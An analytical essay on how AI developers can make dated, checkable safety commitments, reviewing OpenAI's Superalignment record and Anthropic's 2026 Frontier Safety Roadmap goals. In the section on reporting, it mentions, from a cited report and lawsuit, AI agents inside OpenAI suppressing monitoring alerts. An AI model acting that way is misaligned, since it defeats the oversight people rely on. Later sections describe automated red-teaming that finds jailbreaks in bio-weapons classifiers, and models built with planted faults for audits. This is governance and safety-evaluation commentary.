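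A prototype is more informative. Suppose a prototype would work by mid-2027 in 80% of the cases where the final method succeeds and in 40% of the cases where it fails. If the prototype works, the chance of a detector rises from 15% to about 26%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 6%. Outsiders would learn something useful either way, but the detector would probably not be ready in 2028 even if the prototype worked.

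So a developer should choose interim outputs partly for how much they could change its mind. A company that publishes only things it was bound to finish can meet every deadline for years without improving its chances of success. The Superalignment team's paper of December 2023 was real research, published five months after the team's launch, but nobody could have guessed from it that the team was short of chips or that OpenAI would close the team five months later.

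### A date for a report

Of the three kinds of promise, a reporting date is the easiest to keep, and OpenAI already accepts this kind of duty for its buildings. On 5 November 2026, days after voters in several parts of the United States approved limits on data centres, it made promises about the future sites it will own and run. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* lists independent noise studies before each site opens and every year afterwards, and annual reports on hiring and apprenticeships. People living near a site will be able to look up how loud it is, but not how much of its computing goes to alignment research. Noise is easier to measure, but a company already knows how it divides its chips, because it has to assign them.

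A developer can meet a reporting date without disclosing anything useful. If it promised a report in July, two pages about "encouraging progress" would be enough. To prevent this, the developer can say beforehand that the report will cover the staff and compute it used, the projects it started, and the projects it dropped and why. Readers can then notice if any of these is missing.

A company may have legal reasons to limit what it reports. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company's promises about safety deceptive. He cited OpenAI's own October report that AI agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that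 OpenAI had published detailed and independent reports about it. No court has ruled on the claims.

Other companies' lawyers will notice that a candid disclosure ended up in a lawsuit. But vague wording didn't keep OpenAI out of court either. Bonta also complained of a lack of transparency, and the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general assurances, including that OpenAI ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Regulators who want honest reports could count prompt disclosure in a company's favour.

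Outside reviewers can also make it harder for a lab to publish a report with little in it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, source code, training data and OpenAI's own engineers. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of one type of training. OpenAI said that reports would follow, but ITPro gives no dates. The agreements cover models and safeguards, not budgets, though reviewers with that much access could probably check a compute share too.

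### Priorities, secrets, rivals and paperwork

A company that wants to be free to change its mind should mainly avoid promising a particular method. When the Superalignment team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more weight on testing the models the company was building than on theoretical work about future ones. That may have been the right decision, and a rigid pledge could have stood in its way. A developer can still reserve compute for alignment and let its researchers decide how to use it, or reserve it for one year at a time.

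Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by fixing a constant safety share before learning how safety research works. In the cases he tried, the loss was small unless safety work also made models more capable. This is some reassurance, but it comes from one economist's model, and the exception is large, since the AI Futures Project thinks most research is a mixture of safety and capabilities work.

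Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing research than to publishing budgets. A budget percentage reveals little about how a company builds its models, and an auditor can confirm it without releasing the total. The AI Futures Project admits that if companies had to publish all their research, including code, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, and the results would then be less informative about the systems that matter. It would allow agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions.

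Under Anthropic's policy, an independent reviewer also sometimes checks whether the parts Anthropic has cut from a risk report would change its conclusions. GovAI notes that this happens only under narrow conditions. Companies were once more open than they are now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-3 in 2020, and argues for a return to that practice.

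The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer. A company that gives a third of its research budget to safety may fall behind one that gives 3%. Williams and Freund, who want minimum investments, acknowledge this problem. Gan's model suggests a partial solution. If the company takes the extra safety compute from what it sells to customers, its new models arrive on the same dates as before. But his model takes the growth of the company's chip supply as given, and a real company that sold less would have less money to buy chips.

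The remaining options are conditional promises and law. A developer could promise 5% whatever happens and 15% in any year when its two largest competitors publish figures at least as high. This promise is honest because it states its condition. Anthropic's policy already includes a similar commitment on safeguards, under which the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost is comparable. Large shares probably need a legal minimum that applies to everyone. A company still has no excuse not to report, since reporting barely slows it down.

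Reporting takes researchers away from work on problems such as deception in models, but how much time it takes depends on its design. If a team of 40 publishes two reports a year and each takes four people two weeks, reporting uses 16 of the team's roughly 1,840 person-weeks, or under 1%. Publishing all code and results, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would take much more time, and embedded evaluators also need engineers to answer their questions. A company could hire people to do this work. If it takes them from the research team instead, it should disclose that in its report.

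### Rewriting one pledge

"We will invest in interpretability research" is a typical undated pledge. A company could keep it by hiring one intern. The same company could instead make the three dated promises below. The amounts are only illustrations.

| | Promise | A breach | Not a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | In every quarter of 2027 we will use at least 5% of our computing power, adjusted for the speed of the chips, for research into how models work internally. Monitoring our products doesn't count. An auditor will publish the share within 30 days. | The auditor reports 3% for one quarter, or finds product monitoring inside the 5%. | The research finds nothing useful. |
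| **Interim output** | By 30 June 2027 we will publish ten models with planted faults, and the results of our three main interpretability tools on each. | On 1 July there are seven models, or one tool's results are missing. | None of the tools finds a single fault. |
| **Report** | On 31 January 2028 we will publish the staff and compute we used, every project we started or dropped, and our reasons. A reviewer with access to our records will state what we left out. | Nothing appears that day, or the reviewer finds a dropped project that we didn't mention. | We conclude that interpretability isn't worth the money. |

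The adjustment for chip speed is there because of the Superalignment researcher's complaint about the oldest cluster. Without it, a company could supply 5% of its chips but much less than 5% of its computing power.

The June date allows 15 to 30 person-months for the ten models, so six people starting in January should finish between the middle of March and the end of May. That leaves at least a month for delays. The company could still plant faults that its tools find easily, which is a reason to let an outside group choose some of the faults.

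A fair commitment would also list what could excuse a miss, such as a supplier that fails to deliver chips or a security emergency that takes every available engineer. The company should keep that list short, because each exception gives it another way to avoid its commitment.

An input promise also needs a rule for changing course. Suppose that in April 2027 the researchers decide that another approach to detecting deception is more promising. If the company quietly moves the compute, it has broken the promise, even if the decision was good. If the promise had allowed the company to move the compute to other alignment research with 90 days' public notice, the company could switch approaches and still keep the promise.

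## Anthropic's dated safety goals in 2026

Anthropic has tried a looser version of this with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026 in the same policy revision that dropped its commitment to pause. It logs changes to the roadmap and archives the old wording. Defenders of undated pledges would expect Anthropic to miss the roadmap's dates or loosen them. Critics of such pledges would expect it to meet most of the dates, at least where the work depended only on its own staff. By late November, Anthropic had closed eight goals, enough for a rough test of both predictions.

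### What Anthropic undertook to do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to maintain the roadmap, say whether it has met each goal and set new goals when it has. The company's regular Risk Reports must also cover changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company can't achieve it. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, but left the section on the roadmap unchanged from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

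The goals are targets, which Anthropic described in February as "nonbinding but publicly-declared." But its policy requires the company to admit when it misses one, a requirement that OpenAI's Superalignment announcement did not include.

Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons for publishing the roadmap. Many of the goals need people in different departments, with different managers, to work together, and Anthropic hopes that a public goal will be a "forcing function" that makes them do so. It also hopes that other developers will publish their own roadmaps. The public version leaves out some details that could expose trade secrets or help attackers, but every full-time employee can read the whole text.

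### Why Karnofsky wanted reachable goals

Karnofsky's case for the roadmap came from watching the old policy at work. It required Anthropic to make certain models highly resistant to jailbreaks. Researchers had to build classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Other teams had to run the filters cheaply inside the product, decide which customers could have exemptions, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and get partners that offer Anthropic's models to use the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the published requirement got them to cooperate, and that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like it. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

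The security requirement for the same models worked less well because staff disagreed about what it meant. Under one interpretation, the company probably met it without its most ambitious new controls. Under another, the company had to stop skilled engineers from stealing a model they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available.

The requirements for later, more capable models were even harder to meet. People generally took them to mean protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that such models would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without halting or nearly halting development, possibly for years. Staff could try ambitious projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the models came late, but neither option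 gave them much to organise their work around.

He concluded that a public goal drives work best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to stay worth doing. He compared it to running five kilometres, which he would do faster trying to beat his own record than the world record. While drafting the roadmap, he and his colleagues asked who would have to take part in each goal, whether those people thought it was possible, and what might make the company regret it. He expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews to be incentive enough, though he admitted he couldn't be confident.

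The old requirements were based on an estimate of what would keep the danger low, however hard that was. If a company instead bases its goals on what its staff think they can do, it could meet every goal and still be unprepared for its own models. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by expecting to meet most of its goals before AI can automate the work of top research teams.

### Thirteen goals and eight results

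The table lists every dated goal Anthropic had set by 24 November 2026. It includes a follow-up to the report on data retention and two projects that grew out of the first security goal. The labels in the last column are judgements, because Anthropic doesn't sort its goals this way.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Status on 24 November 2026 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, logged on 2 April | Input |
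| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March | Interim output |
| Set a new data-retention goal or announce that there won't be one | 11 May 2026 | None | Met on 5 May, with no new goal | Report |
| Moonshot: Phase 1 of a mock research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", except physical security | Interim output |
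| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, logged on 8 July | Interim output |
| Moonshot: prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | New name in October | Achieved, in Anthropic's judgement | Interim output |
| Alignment: keep training in line with Claude's Constitution and check the results | 1 October 2026 | One clause clarified on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly done | Interim outputs and continuing checks |
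| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Interim output |
| Automated red-teaming as good as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October | Outcome, on a narrow test |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Outcome, on some products |
| Central, AI-monitored records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Interim output |
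| Policy proposal on the pace of AI, or an explanation | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Report |
| "Strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added on 19 October | Open | Interim output |

Anthropic did not commit to a number of staff, a sum of money or a share of computing power in any of the thirteen goals, though GovAI had suggested that kind of commitment. The only goal about inputs was to start some projects.

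Of the eight closed goals, Anthropic met six on or close to their original dates, met one four and a half months late, and retired one. That is a good record, but three of the six were easy to meet, since they required Anthropic only to start a project, write an internal report and announce a decision. Of the other five, Anthropic met three on or close to their original dates, and five goals are too few to show much. Anthropic also described its confidence in words such as "high" and "moderate", so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

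### Red-teaming, security and policy

The automated red-teaming goal is the best evidence in the roadmap that a company can put a date on safety research. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the February wording, in which the company had only "moderate confidence" and warned that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict".

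In February, Anthropic said it would judge success by whether its internal findings were more substantial overall than the bounty's. It compared its automated system with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

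Luck probably doesn't explain the result. If the system were only as good as the best human, and its three results on each question always went the same way, it would win at least seven of the eight questions about 3.5% of the time. But Anthropic designed, ran and judged the comparison. It says it will publish a longer account, which should explain who scored the results and whether the system's builders had seen the human submissions. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used only the biological-weapons classifiers.

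General progress in AI may have helped too. A more capable model is probably better at finding jailbreaks, so this score may rise on its own as models improve, like many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied. That would make the date easier to meet, but it would also mean that attackers will soon have better tools.

Anthropic postponed only one deadline, which was for one of its moonshot projects. These projects explore unusual defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic listed seven candidates in February and had chosen two by April. One was a small mock-up of a research environment with isolated networks, to find out how much such security would slow people down. Phase 1, an inventory of components with a first estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader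 list of security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity and listed the controls it would need, but it had done little on physical security. "Substantive components" is a lenient standard, but the postponement still seems reasonable because Anthropic announced it before the deadline and gave a reason that readers could assess. The work also appears to have had practical results, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

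The other moonshot project was a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic could use this check to tell if an intruder had altered a model. Anthropic now signs all the text its models exchange internally, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. Its *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on progress in this area, so outsiders can examine some of the work.

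The log has been useful even for small errors. In May, Anthropic (2026) set one of the moonshot deadlines for 30 September, but in June it was listing the date as 15 September. It corrected the date on 29 July and logged the mistake as a typo. Without that entry, a reader comparing the June version with the corrected one would have seen the deadline slip by two weeks for no stated reason.

Anthropic graded its policy goal more generously. The goal was to publish proposals for managing AI risks globally by 1 July, and Anthropic decided that its Advanced AI Framework met it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as a roadmap from transparency rules to a legal power to block dangerous deployments. But the framework, dated June, is narrower than the goal. Anthropic (2026) wrote it "primarily with the US federal government in mind", while noting that many of its principles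 apply more broadly. On 8 July Anthropic promised a replacement goal, but it did not set one until 19 October.

The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic should keep customers' data, which it uses to detect misuse. The staff finished their report three days early, but it is internal, so outsiders can't judge it. On 5 May Anthropic decided against setting a new public goal. It was already planning a major project on the subject, and it thought other internal processes would push the work along without a public date.

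That is a good reason if the date is only meant to motivate staff. But a date also lets outsiders see whether the work got done, and they need that check just as much when staff are already motivated. Anthropic said it would publish its thinking on the project but did not say when.

### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude family of models to have. The alignment goal, due on 1 October, was to make Anthropic's existing checks against the Constitution more complete and systematic. On 19 October, Anthropic reported on the goal's several parts and retired the goal.

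| Part of the goal | Anthropic's confidence in February | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution | Moderate | Done at first, then dropped as a routine because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Assess the alignment of new models | High | Done, with results published for all assessed models |
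| Use interpretability in those assessments | Moderate | "An important part" of the method, with evidence in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team its own arguments that models are aligned | High, on a plain reading | Done and published, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic's results were almost the opposite of what it had expected. By its own account, the interpretability work it had doubted became standard practice, while its red-teaming fell short. It had warned in February, though, that its earlier red-teaming exercises were limited and that it would need to do more.

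Anthropic's report on interpretability also leaves open whether the company met its goal of getting "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", meaning information that testing a model's behaviour would miss. Anthropic reported that system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, now feature interpretability evidence, but that evidence could show only what researchers already knew from behavioural tests.

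Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it reflected on which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about its thinking. This is partly persuasive. Defenders of undated pledges warn that researchers waste time if they keep running a check that finds nothing new just to meet a published goal. Alignment is also the area where researchers agree least about what success would look like, so it makes sense that Anthropic found it harder to choose a good target there than in security.

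A less charitable reader would note that the deadline passed on 1 October and Anthropic added nothing to its public log until 19 October, when it assessed the goal and removed it in a single entry without setting a new date. The remaining plan is to update the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, which was probably the easiest part. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal, although the monitoring goal due on 1 January also covers whether training follows the Constitution.

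The immaturity of the science better explains why Anthropic decided to rethink the goal than why it fell short on red-teaming. Anthropic had expected to test its assessments on deliberately misaligned models, and researchers know how to build these and roughly how long one takes. Anthropic could have promised, say, five such models by October and checked whether it had built them. It gave no reason for doing less than it had intended. Perhaps it was short of staff, or perhaps it found that the exercises taught it little, which would be a research result that other developers could use.

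Anthropic designed its check on training data to find conflicts that Claude could detect, and neither the first run nor a later rerun on another sample flagged any. The check also needs more explanation, because either the data were clean or Claude missed the problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting some bad examples and seeing whether Claude flags them, as researchers do when they test audits.

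Still, readers can make these criticisms only because Anthropic published the original wording, its level of confidence and its admission that it fell short. If it had promised in February only to "invest in alignment", it would have had no specific goal to retire in October.

There will be two chances under the policy to get a clearer answer. Anthropic's next Risk Report must cover any failure to meet a goal, so the company will have to decide whether a retired goal counts as a missed one. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, and could reasonably ask whether a rule about updating one document amounts to the "concrete plans" for progress on alignment that the policy requires.

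Anthropic has removed consistent alignment audits from the list of goals in its roadmap, but the roadmap's expectations for early 2027 still include them among the goals "listed above".

### A goal that Anthropic can't miss

On 19 October Anthropic added its publish-or-explain goal on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. Anthropic's current policy proposals focus on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems. But it thinks governments may also need to target the speed of AI development, because automated research could advance faster than safety work.

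Either a proposal or an explanation meets the goal, which makes the format attractive for work with unpredictable results. The staff don't have to publish a bad proposal to meet a deadline, and the public will learn something on a known day even if the idea fails. For data retention, Anthropic used a weaker version that committed it only to announcing that there would be no new goal, though it also gave its reasons.

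The publish-or-explain format also removes most of the pressure that Karnofsky wanted from public goals. A team that did no work until January could still meet the date by writing two paragraphs on why the subject is difficult. If Anthropic had written the alignment goal this way, its 19 October entry would have counted as a success, 18 days late. Anyone scoring a developer's record should therefore count publish-or-explain goals separately, or a company could improve its average by setting more of them.

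Anthropic could make the explanation harder to fake by saying in advance what it must contain, such as the options the company considered, the objection that ruled out each one, and what would make the company reconsider. Setting a date to revisit the question would also help.

The goal due on 15 December has no such alternative. Anthropic says it will publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with much deeper access to a company's models and internal information than outside testers usually get. The proposal has to cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Readers can check the published proposal against those three points.

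Anthropic was working on both subjects before either date arrived. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out what he called an early outline of possible legislation on frontier AI. Its five principles include embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace development. He added that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepted the Advanced AI Framework for its July goal, so it might also decide that an essay or a follow-up to it meets these two goals. But an outline that only lists embedded evaluators as a principle would not meet the December goal as Anthropic wrote it.

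### Marking its own work

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, pointed out in early 2026 that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so would be "grading its own homework". According to thezvi, the new policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust".

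The record since then gives both of them some support. Anthropic has counted seven of its eight closed goals as complete, one of them without its physical security work, and has described the eighth as retired. An outside reviewer might have accepted most of these results, but would probably have recorded the alignment goal as partly missed and asked why the policy framework was aimed mainly at one country. However, Anthropic volunteered the shortfall in red-teaming and the neglect of physical security, which a company determined to look good would have left out.

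Anthropic's existing outside checks don't fill this gap. The annual reviewer looks at procedure and "not substantive outcomes". The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when the report covers models that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from it. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of review and that it is treating the practice as an experiment.

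Outside reviewers can be useful even when they broadly agree with the company. On 28 October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported that METR had questioned the method behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. It would take such a reviewer little extra work to grade the roadmap too, since it has few goals and most have a stated test.

GovAI also saw merit in the roadmap. Williams and Freund thought it was easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans were realistic from near-term goals than from the undefined standards in the old policy, and they hoped that other companies would publish roadmaps too. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the release of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023.

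The roadmap doesn't seem to have had the same effect. By the end of November 2026, nine months after Anthropic published it, no other frontier developer appears to have produced a comparable list of dated safety goals. OpenAI's best-known dates are for automating research. Karnofsky hoped that outsiders would compare the companies' roadmaps and push each company to improve its own, but they can't make that comparison if only Anthropic has published one.

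To spread good practices, Amodei asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in copying it. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he liked the idea but suspected some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets for other companies "woefully inadequate", so he thinks copying it would not be enough.

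### Measures outside the roadmap

Some of Anthropic's largest safety measures of the year were never on the roadmap. Amodei announced in the essay of 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of earlier transfers, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

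According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.

Anthropic controls all of these measures, so it could promise them in advance. The waiting period is already exact enough for an embedded evaluator to check. Outsiders could follow the staff transfers if Anthropic added them to the roadmap with a headcount and an end date. Before January, Anthropic could also publish the list of improvements it wants to see before training begins.
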